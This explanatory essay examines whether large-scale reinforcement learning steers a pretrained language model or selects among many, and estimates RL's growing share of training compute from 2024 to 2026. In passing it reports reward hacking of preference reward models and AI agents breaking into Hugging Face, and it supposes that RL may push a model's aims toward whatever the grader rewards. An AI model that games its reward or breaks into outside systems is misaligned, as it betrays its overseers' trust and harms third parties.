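# Reinforcement learning's growing share of training compute: does it still steer one model, or select among many?

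## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model, and what selection and steering mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on the results of its own attempts. The model tries a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models apply RL late, after the network has learned to predict text. For several years RL used a small part of the computing budget, and researchers usually thought that pretraining on text gave the model its knowledge and abilities, while RL made small adjustments to how the model used them.

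That picture dates from a time when nearly all the growth in training compute was in pretraining. OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and much of its progress came from that, according to Toby Ord in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. OpenAI scaled it up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired that model. Developers turned to running large amounts of RL on pretrained models, and RL's share of training compute has grown quickly since 2024. If as much compute goes into RL as into pretraining, is RL still a local adjustment to one model, or has it become a search that could end at many different models, with the reward determining which?

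### The stages of training

In pretraining, a network learns from a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The resulting base model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gave George W. Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

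Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now on a curated set of prompts with good responses, and the developer normally counts prediction errors only on the responses. Lambert estimates that around a million prompts are enough, with each weight change a tenth to a hundredth the size of those in pretraining. SFT trains the model to imitate answers that a person or another model has already written.

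In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answer instead of training on a written one, and the only training signal is a score for the whole attempt. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over its outputs in each situation, and a rollout is one complete attempt, from prompt to scored result.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the numbers for a large RL run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, without SFT first.

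First the model made 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic, for a total of 512, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. Then a program scored each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the submitted code against test cases. It added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, but the score did not depend on how the model had reasoned.

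Next, the training algorithm compared each rollout with the others for the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0 (leaving the format reward aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The weight update then raises the probability of the rollouts with positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to their advantages. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a bad step in a solution that happened to come out right.

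Two brakes limit the change. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push an output's probability beyond a set ratio of what it was when the model sampled it. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy, so that the quantity it maximizes is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference, $D_{\text{KL}}$ a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed each stretch of training, but it did not tie the final model to the base model.

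DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million scored rollouts. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the rise came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of an attempt.

When all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no training signal. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, showed this on a toy task that rewarded a model only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, learned it after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. This obstacle is specific to all-or-nothing rewards. With accurate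 partial credit, Clay and colleagues could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed.

### Human preferences and checkable tasks

The training step is much the same whatever produces the score, but the source of the score determines how long a developer can usefully keep training.

The older kind of RL on language models uses scores based on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is usually $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores the reward model assigns and $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score higher. Developers use this method for tone, format, helpfulness and refusing harmful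 requests, where no answer key exists.

The newer kind uses tasks that a program can check. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where a grader has to judge clarity and completeness, with a request for the sum of all primes below 20, where a short script checks for 77. For a coding task, the check may be a few unit tests. A model asked to write a Fibonacci function, for example, earns its reward if the function returns the right values for 0, 1 and 10. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training along these lines, with form coming from SFT, taste from preference tuning against a learned judge, and judgment from RL against a program.

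Preference training soon goes wrong because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that trains against it for long enough finds where the approximation fails. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In the second RL stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400, because it found that more could lead to reward hacking. Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with three RL stages made up almost entirely of checkable reasoning in mathematics, puzzles and code, followed by a short fourth stage of preference training that tuned the model for chat.

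A program that checks answers can be exploited too, but it does not drift in the same way, and a developer can generate checkable problems in bulk. Lambert notes that RL on such tasks can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, where SFT makes one or two passes. Agent tasks add to the compute needed. When the task is to repair a software project, a rollout may include opening files, editing them and running tests over many turns before it is scored. Checkable tasks therefore drive the growth in RL compute, and most of the disagreement about steering and selection concerns them. Preference RL is short and stays close to the starting model, so it fits the older picture of steering one model fairly well.

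### Selection and control

The vocabulary for the disagreement comes largely from *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay on optimization in general by the AI alignment theorist Abram Demski. He argued that people were using the word "optimizer" for two different things.

Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that repeatedly builds a candidate, such as a set of network weights, and gets feedback on how good it is, then outputs a single choice. The simplest selection process is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others. Natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats the filtering over many generations.

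The standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and actuators, and it flies once, so nobody can try a thousand paths with the same missile and keep the best one. The other paths are only hypothetical. Each turn affects where the missile ends up and which turns it can still make.

The most visible difference between selection and control is the number of candidates, since a selection process can try any option in its space and a controller realizes only one. Demski also considers the quality of the feedback. If candidates can be scored exactly and with little effort, brute force is enough. As the effort of scoring goes to infinity, search degenerates into control, because it must output one option without knowing how good it is. But feedback alone doesn't determine which process is which. A thermostat with perfect information about the room is still a controller,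 and a chess program that scores moves by rough estimates is still searching.

Another possible way to distinguish selection from control is whether earlier choices limit later ones. In selection, every option stays available, and looking at one does not change the value of another. Demski's awkward case is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with fixed, unknown odds. Pulling one lever changes nothing about the others, but Demski counts the problem as control because the gambler wins or loses real money on each pull.

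This leads to the criterion Demski rates highest, whether only the final output counts. A selection process can produce many bad outputs as long as the last one is good, whereas a controller has to perform well throughout. Even this criterion fails for evolution, which is plainly selection but has no final output. Demski ends up treating selection and control as two clusters without a sharp border, and possibly as two ways of analysing a process.

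RL on a language model has features of both clusters. For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 candidates, and a program scored every one. No attempt affected any other, so this looks like selection. But training optimizes the weights, and there was only one candidate set of weights at a time. Each step started from the weights the previous step had produced, and the model could learn only from the rollouts its current policy happened to generate. That is a single path with feedback along the way, as with the missile. In other ways the training resembled selection, because the intermediate models served no users, DeepSeek could have gone back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) at any time, and only the final model mattered. Demski remarks that RL grew up as a theory of agents that must act well while they learn, and that people now very often use it offline to produce a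 good agent. Demski also classes gradient descent, the procedure that changes the weights, as selection, so identifying the algorithm doesn't settle the classification.

### Optimization power in bits

Whichever cluster a process belongs to, one can ask how much optimization it has done. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed a unit. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, and let $p$ be the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome the process achieved. The optimization power is

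$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits}$$

Keeping the best of 1,024 random candidates typically yields one in the top 1,024th of the range, which is about 10 bits of selection because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Each further bit requires twice as many candidates, so 20 bits takes about a million and 30 bits about a billion. Blind sampling soon becomes impractical, so a process that reaches 100 bits must be learning from its failures.

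A commenter on the essay correctly objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials. It records how rare a result is, but not the resources used to reach it. This is convenient for comparing an RL run with a choice among many candidates, because both go on one scale, but the resources then have to be counted separately.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Demski points out that a selection process comes with a given space of options, while for a controller someone has to decide what the alternatives were. For RL on a language model, the obvious baseline is the base model's own output. This excludes the bits that pretraining supplied in getting from random strings to fluent, mostly relevant text, and leaves only RL's contribution. Measured from random strings, RL's contribution would be tiny compared with pretraining's, and some of the disagreement over whether RL does "a lot" comes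 from this choice of baseline.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers measure the base model's output by sampling it repeatedly. pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a task is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is. For a single task with success chance $p$ per independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a base model solves a task once in 1,024 attempts on average, its pass@1 is about 0.1% and its pass@1,024 is about 63%. A user with a reliable checker could therefore get the answer most of the time by sampling 1,024 attempts and keeping one that passes. RL that makes the model solve the task nearly every time moves roughly 10 bits of selection (log₂ 1,024) from sampling into the weights.

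On a benchmark of many tasks, pass@k can also distinguish models that have the same pass@1. Two models might each score 5% on pass@1, one because it has a 5% chance on every task and the other because it always solves a twentieth of the tasks and never solves the rest. With 32 attempts per task, the first reaches about 81%, while the second stays at 5%. They are very different starting points for RL with all-or-nothing scoring, since the first will succeed at least once on most tasks and the second will never succeed on 95% of them.

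Qu (2026) notes in *Primitives and Paths* that a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a solution with zero probability from a very rare one, so a claim that the base model cannot solve a problem means only that it did not solve it within the number of tries sampled. Qu also warns that large $k$ produces accidental successes when the answer space is small. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit the correct answer to a given problem within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Qu therefore recommends checking a sample of the successful attempts for valid reasoning.

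### The steering view, and where the positions part

The steering view holds that RL makes local changes to one pretrained model, and that this starting point largely determines the result. Lambert describes a similar view, which he calls the elicitation interpretation, and compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis. The team can make the car much faster over the season, but only within the limits of the chassis it starts with. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes behaviours the model could already reach more reliable, from creation, which expands what the model can reach. On the steering view, RL is nearly all elicitation.

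Clay and colleagues argue that post-training can be understood as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution, because it penalizes distance from the reference policy. The argument is strong when the reference stays fixed at the starting model, but weaker for a run like R1-Zero, where the reference changed about 26 times. Lambert expects the elicitation idea to hold for lighter post-training recipes but to fail for the compute-intensive ones at the frontier.

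Against it stands the selection view, on which RL at sufficient scale picks out whatever scores well, so that the reward largely fixes the result and the starting point matters less and less. The nested view divides the question by level: a single run steers, while the developer's choice among runs, checkpoints and tasks selects. (Demski, too, notes that one kind of process often sits inside the other.)

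What RL does to the pretrained policy "remains debated", in the words of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), and the debate is partly about words. But the positions do lead to different expectations on four points of fact:

1. **What a unit of RL compute buys.** If RL draws out what the base model already has, returns should flatten as that stock runs down, and a better base model should raise the ceiling. If RL selects, then more of it should keep paying wherever a good reward exists.
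2. **Whether RL finds solutions that the starting model lacked.** The usual test is pass@k at large $k$. Qu reports evidence on both sides: in some experiments the base model catches up with its RL-trained version once it gets enough attempts, and in others RL teaches combinations of skills that the base model had only separately. Qu's own position is that the question has no single answer independent of what the base model can already do.
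3. **How far RL moves the weights and the outputs.** Local adjustment ought to leave the trained model close to where it started, and to leave its behaviour on unrelated tasks mostly alone. Distance in weights and distance in behaviour may come apart, so both need measuring.
4. **Whether more RL changes what a model pursues.** Two models can solve the same problems for different reasons, one because it does what the user asked and the other because it seeks whatever the grader rewards. On the steering view, a model's aims should come mostly from pretraining and the light shaping after it, and stay put as RL grows. The selection view predicts that they drift toward the reward, including the parts of it that nobody intended.

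## How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, probably used about 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4, which used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. By late 2026 outside analysts estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used several times as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. Only some of these figures come from the developers, and the figures are in three different units: FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), GPU-hours and money.

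The RL share is RL compute divided by the total compute of the final training run. Most sources give the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. If that ratio is $r$ and other post-training is negligible, the share is $r/(1+r)$. The two are nearly equal when RL is small (a ratio of 3.75% is a share of 3.6%), but a ratio of 100% is a share of 50%.

### Where the compute goes

In pretraining, all the GPUs process existing text and adjust the weights. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a common arrangement for RL that divides the GPUs into two groups. Generators run the model to produce rollouts, while trainers update the weights from the scored rollouts and send the new weights back. Either group can be left waiting for the other. Khatri and colleagues compared a setup that alternates between generating a batch and training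 on it with one in which the generators run continuously and receive new weights mid-stream. Both reached about the same performance, but the second used less compute because fewer GPUs sat idle.

Generating rollouts usually takes most of the GPU time but not most of the arithmetic. Producing a token is usually counted as about 2 FLOP per active weight, and training on it as about 6, because training adds a backward pass. But a generator produces each rollout one token at a time and has to read the weights from memory for every token, which leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. If generators run at 5% of peak speed and trainers at 30%, then per weight and token, generators need 2/0.05 = 40 units of GPU time and trainers need 6/0.30 = 20. In this example, rollouts take two thirds of the GPU time and a quarter of the FLOP.

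Rollout time depends heavily on the task. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 7 minutes in mathematics and science, 34 minutes in competitive programming, and 93 minutes and 249 turns in software engineering. Long rollouts also fill the generators' memory, since the model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token. Lambert adds that developers also use compute in two ways that small research runs mostly don't. They have other language models grade tasks that no program can check, and they monitor what the model does during training. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at about 20% of the compute being monitored.

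Coding tasks also need somewhere to run the code. Rush mentions in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built a platform for running hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments.

### Why FLOP, GPU-hours and money give different shares

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between the units with this formula:

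$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times U \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Here $U$ is utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assume 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL, because RL consists largely of generating text.

Converting the ratio of RL to pretraining compute from FLOP to GPU-hours means multiplying it by pretraining utilization divided by RL utilization. This factor is 2 at the midpoints of the two utilization ranges (0.25 for pretraining and 0.125 for RL), but it can be as low as 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 or as high as 0.35/0.05 = 7. If a developer splits a run's FLOP evenly, RL could take anywhere from 43% to 88% of the GPU-hours. The appendix to the same article uses a lower range for RL utilization, 0.01 to 0.10, which would put RL's share at 60% to 97%. Whether a run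 is "mostly RL" in GPU-hours can therefore depend on which utilization figures are used.

Costs also depend on the price of the hardware. On Nvidia's H800 chip, at $2 per GPU-hour and the mid-range utilizations, $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost about $22 million in pretraining and $45 million in RL. The gap narrows if a developer pays less for the chips that generate rollouts than for the ones that train, and widens if the budget also includes writing tasks and running coding environments.

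The amount of computing that a FLOP or a GPU-hour represents also varies. An H800 can do about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ on 8-bit ones, so a FLOP count means little without the precision. The work done in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, and Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 for their largest experiment, but on Nvidia's newer GB200.

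### The small beginnings: o1, R1-Zero and o3

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with a chart of its AIME accuracy against training compute, but left the numbers off the compute axis. The usual figure for o1 is therefore an outside estimate. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated that the total compute used to train the first reasoning models was about 1.01 times that of the base model.

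The best-documented figure from this period is for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's paper, report that it used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI gave a much higher number. It relied on Ege Erdil's estimate that RL for DeepSeek-R1 took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and 2 trillion generated tokens, or about 20% of pretraining compute. The choice of units can't explain the difference, because RL uses GPUs less fully than pretraining does, so the ratio of RL to pretraining should be smaller in FLOP than in GPU-hours. Even at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H800-hours come to only about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The token count also looks too high. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, at no more than 32,768 tokens each, make at most about 170 billion tokens, less than a tenth of Erdil's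 figure. R1 went through its own RL stages, but they would have had to generate about ten times as many tokens as the whole R1-Zero run to make up the difference.

Applying Denain and Wu's utilization range to DeepSeek's GPU-hours gives a better estimate of about $2 \times 10^{22}$ to $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 0.6% to 2.4% of Epoch AI's figure of $3 \times 10^{24}$ for pretraining. R1 scored about as well as o1 on benchmarks, so this range makes Ord's 1% figure for o1 more plausible, although o1 was probably a larger model and OpenAI may have trained it more or less efficiently.

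Epoch AI also used technical reports to estimate RL compute in two smaller cases. Nvidia disclosed 140,000 H100-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converted to about $10^{23}$ FLOP, under 1% of the pretraining compute of the Llama model it started from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through only 90 RL steps, which Epoch AI put at under $10^{20}$ FLOP, or less than 0.01% of pretraining. Both models scored well, but they had first imitated reasoning written by other companies' models (DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia, o3-mini for Microsoft), so some of the RL behind their abilities was done by those companies.

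In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. It isn't clear whether the $0.1 million and $1 million figures were estimates for particular models.

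OpenAI then raised RL compute about tenfold from o1 to o3, which it released four months later. This number comes from a chart in OpenAI's launch video, and the presenters did not explain its compute axis. Epoch AI argued that the axis must show RL compute alone. It reasoned that the earliest version of o1 on the chart, with four orders of magnitude less compute than o3, could hardly have scored around 25% on AIME if that were its total training compute. Khatri and colleagues put the increase at more than tenfold. OpenAI did not disclose the absolute amount for either model.

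### How a tenfold increase changes the total

In Ord's example, total training compute was 1.01 times pretraining compute for o1 and 1.1 times for o3. On those numbers, OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which raised total training compute by about 9%. The table extends this calculation with pretraining compute held fixed.

| RL compute as a percentage of pretraining | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | RL share of the run | Increase in the total over the row above |
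|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1% | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2 | 50% | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 91% | 5.5× |
| 10,000% | 101 | 99% | 9.2× |

A developer that starts at 1% can multiply RL compute by a hundred and still not double its total. The next tenfold step multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that each one costs nearly the full factor of ten. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had scaled RL up by a factor of about a million since they began, for at most a doubling of total training cost. Another factor of a million would multiply the cost by a million. (Ord also argues that each step in RL buys less than the same step in pretraining.)

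Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the overall budget limits how fast RL can grow. Epoch AI estimates that total training compute grows about fourfold a year. Suppose a developer spends one unit of compute on each stage and then puts all its budget growth into RL. In the first year its total rises from 2 units to 8, so RL can rise from 1 to 7. In the second year the total rises to 32 and RL to 31, a factor of 4.4. After that, RL compute grows at about the same rate as the total.

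### Parity, and what counts as RL

xAI was the first large developer to present a model at parity. Its launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart with pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange, and Ord read it as showing roughly equal amounts. Khatri and colleagues describe the jump in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the one from o1 to o3. The figure is xAI's own, though it came in a promotional chart, and a chart for an audience is weaker evidence than a count of GPU-hours in a paper.

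Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to parity between RL and pretraining compute by October 2025, but had not quite reached it. Some evidence supports this for OpenAI. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the company used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so its gains over 18 months came only from post-training and RL compute. Ord inferred from benchmark charts that GPT-5 used about ten times as much RL compute as o3. If o3's RL compute was really 10% of its pretraining compute, GPT-5 would be at parity. Ord doubts that it is, so at least one of these rough figures is probably somewhat high.

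Smaller companies that start from someone else's model can pass parity between RL and pretraining with less compute of their own. In February 2026 Cursor released Composer 1.5, a coding model. According to the agency Digital Applied, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and total post-training compute exceeded the compute used to pretrain that model. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a digest of Cursor's announcement, also gives the factor of 20. The total covers all post-training, so RL alone may have been slightly below parity. If nearly all of it was RL, then RL compute for Composer 1 must already have been around 5% of pretraining compute or more.

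Cursor's *Composer* product page attributes 85% of the compute for a later model, Composer 2.5, to "additional training and RL", and the rest to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, the models from the Chinese company Moonshot on which Cursor built. The 85% includes more pretraining as well as RL, so it overstates RL's share. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes this continued pretraining. For the previous model, Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a large body of mostly code, then a short phase of supervised fine-tuning, then RL.

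Cursor hasn't published how much of its 85% went to RL. If all of Moonshot's 15% was pretraining, RL made up more than half of the total only if it took more than 50/85, or about 59%, of Cursor's compute. That seems likely for a model that Cursor trained on rollouts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Moonshot may also have done some RL before releasing its model, which would raise RL's share of the total.

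This last complication is now common. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) announced a coding model that the company made by running RL on Kimi K3, a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion weights that had already gone through extensive RL for coding. SWE-2's RL share would have to include both companies' RL, because counting only Cognition's would understate it.

According to Lambert, several developers, including DeepSeek and Nvidia, now use RL to train a set of specialist models and then train one final model to reproduce the specialists' outputs. Whether the final model has a high RL share depends on whether one counts the RL used to train the specialists.

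### What developers disclosed in late 2026

The broadest estimate for 2026, which Lambert cites from SemiAnalysis, breaks down the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic by type of work. Pretraining fell from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections. By these figures, post-training and RL went from using about 7% as much compute as pretraining to almost eight times as much.

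These percentages differ from the RL shares compared here. They are percentages of all the compute the companies used, including for serving customers, and they count experiments and abandoned runs as well as final runs, which use only a minority of research compute. Pretraining's percentage can also fall without the companies doing less pretraining. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. Pretraining's percentage fell by a factor of about ten over a slightly later period. If Anthropic grew at a similar rate, the two companies' pretraining compute held steady or rose, and their post-training compute grew roughly two hundredfold.

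On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute, and that some used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) both report the statement. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, backslashN relayed a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes post-training and RL.

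The statement covers only most Claude models, so the largest ones, the Mythos and Fable models, could have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN. Nesov also noted that it does not specify whether the operations were 8-bit or 16-bit. Anthropic made a similar statement in early 2025, when it told Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a $10^{26}$ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick added this to an article on the model.

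McCandlish's ceiling limits the amount of RL but not its share. A model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in total could be 10% RL or 90%. Anthropic has not said how the total divides. In September 2026, it began to report how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but company-wide allocation is different from the RL share of one model's final run. OpenAI and Google have published no RL share for their flagship models either. McCandlish said that developers generally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's would hurt the company competitively.

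### Epoch AI's forecast and what followed

In its May 2025 article, Epoch AI forecast that if developers kept increasing RL compute tenfold every few months, as OpenAI had between o1 and o3, it would reach the frontier of total training compute (then a little over $10^{26}$ FLOP) perhaps within a year. RL compute would then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

The first part of Epoch AI's forecast held up well. Two months later, xAI showed its chart of reinforcement learning compute at parity with pretraining. Cursor passed its base model's pretraining compute within nine months, and the SemiAnalysis series has post-training far above pretraining by the end of 2026. But these are mostly comparisons with pretraining, and Epoch AI was forecasting an absolute level. Composer 1.5 could use more compute than its base model's pretraining and still be far smaller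 than the world's largest training runs. The overestimate for DeepSeek-R1 hardly affected the forecast, because if compute grows tenfold every three to five months, a tenfold error shifts the date by only three to five months.

Nobody has published RL compute for successive models from one large developer since 2025, so the predicted slowdown is harder to check, but the Anthropic figure allows a rough test. If o3 used about $10^{24}$ FLOP of RL in early 2025, 10% of the roughly $10^{25}$ that Ord gives for pretraining, then tenfold growth every four months would have taken RL compute to $10^{29}$ FLOP by December 2026, a thousand times McCandlish's ceiling. Fourfold growth per year, starting from an RL run of $10^{25}$ FLOP at parity in mid-2025, gives about $8 \times 10^{25}$, just under the ceiling. This match is partly luck, because the comparison crosses companies and Anthropic believes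 it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But those differences are too small to explain a thousandfold gap, so the early pace can't have lasted.

Epoch AI named two other things that could limit RL. Developers might need many parallel experiments to find out which tasks and rewards work, and they might run short of suitable problems, since RL needs tasks that are difficult, varied and possible to score. Cursor ran short of hard problems while training Composer 2.5, because the model began to solve most of them. It then selected and created harder tasks as the run went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase with a large set of tests, and the model has to rebuild the feature so that the tests pass again.

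## The case that reinforcement learning only steers the pretrained model

A large RL share doesn't by itself count against the steering view. More compute allows more attempts, but people who hold the view care more about where the attempts come from. In RL the model generates its own training data, so training can raise the probability only of outputs the model already produces some of the time. On this view, a hundredfold increase in RL compute makes the model better at choosing among a set of outputs that pretraining fixed.

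### Training on the model's own samples

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) write in *RL's Razor* that on-policy RL, which trains on attempts sampled from the current model, "constrains learning to outputs already given non-negligible probability by the base model". In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can teach the model an answer it would never have written by training on that answer, but in RL the model has to produce the answer itself before training can reinforce it.

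Reinforcement learning can take a very long time to find a correct answer that the base model rarely produces. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts. If it makes 16 attempts each time the question comes up in training, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, all 16 would fail more than 99.99% of the time, giving no training signal under all-or-nothing scoring. If DeepSeek had spent all 5.3 million attempts of the run on that one question, the base model would have got it right about five times.

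The starting model can also decide the outcome when it does earn rewards. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) studies multi-step tasks in which a wrong step sometimes still leads to the right final answer. In a simple construction of this kind, RL provably succeeds if the base model picks the correct step often enough at the start. If the base model picks it too rarely, the correct step brings no clear advantage in final reward, even though the reward function is the same. RL then raises the probability of the flawed route instead, and the model gets stuck there.

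Experiments on whether RL ever adds abilities to real models have had mixed results. However, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as a leash, because RL made some of the base model's existing successes more reliable but lost others.

### The best policy under a penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) expressed the idea as a formula in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They began with RL that maximizes reward alone, where the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and a better reward would not prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text were the best, nobody would want a language model that wrote only that text. Researchers had already seen milder forms of collapse, such as lost fluency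 and variety, in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

The usual remedy is the penalty for distance from a reference policy, here the base policy $\pi_0$. One can rewrite the penalized objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \left[ \log Z - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \right], \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

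where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. It gives each output $x$ its base probability times $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, rescaled. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and RL approximates the updated distribution.

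Take a question with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and set $\beta$ to 0.2. Every correct answer gains a factor of $e^{1/0.2} = e^5 \approx 148$, and wrong answers gain nothing. If the base model is right 1% of the time, the best policy is right

$$\frac{0.01 \times 148}{0.01 \times 148 + 0.99} \approx 60\%$$

of the time. If the base model is right once in a million times, the best policy is right about 0.015% of the time, or once in some 6,700 attempts.

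The penalty gives the steering view its strongest form. Under it, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has 148 times the base model's odds of a correct answer, whatever those odds were. That is about 7 doublings, and a model that starts at one in a million needs about 20 to be right half the time. More compute can bring the model closer to $\pi^*$, but it can't change $\pi^*$, which depends only on the base model, the reward and $\beta$.

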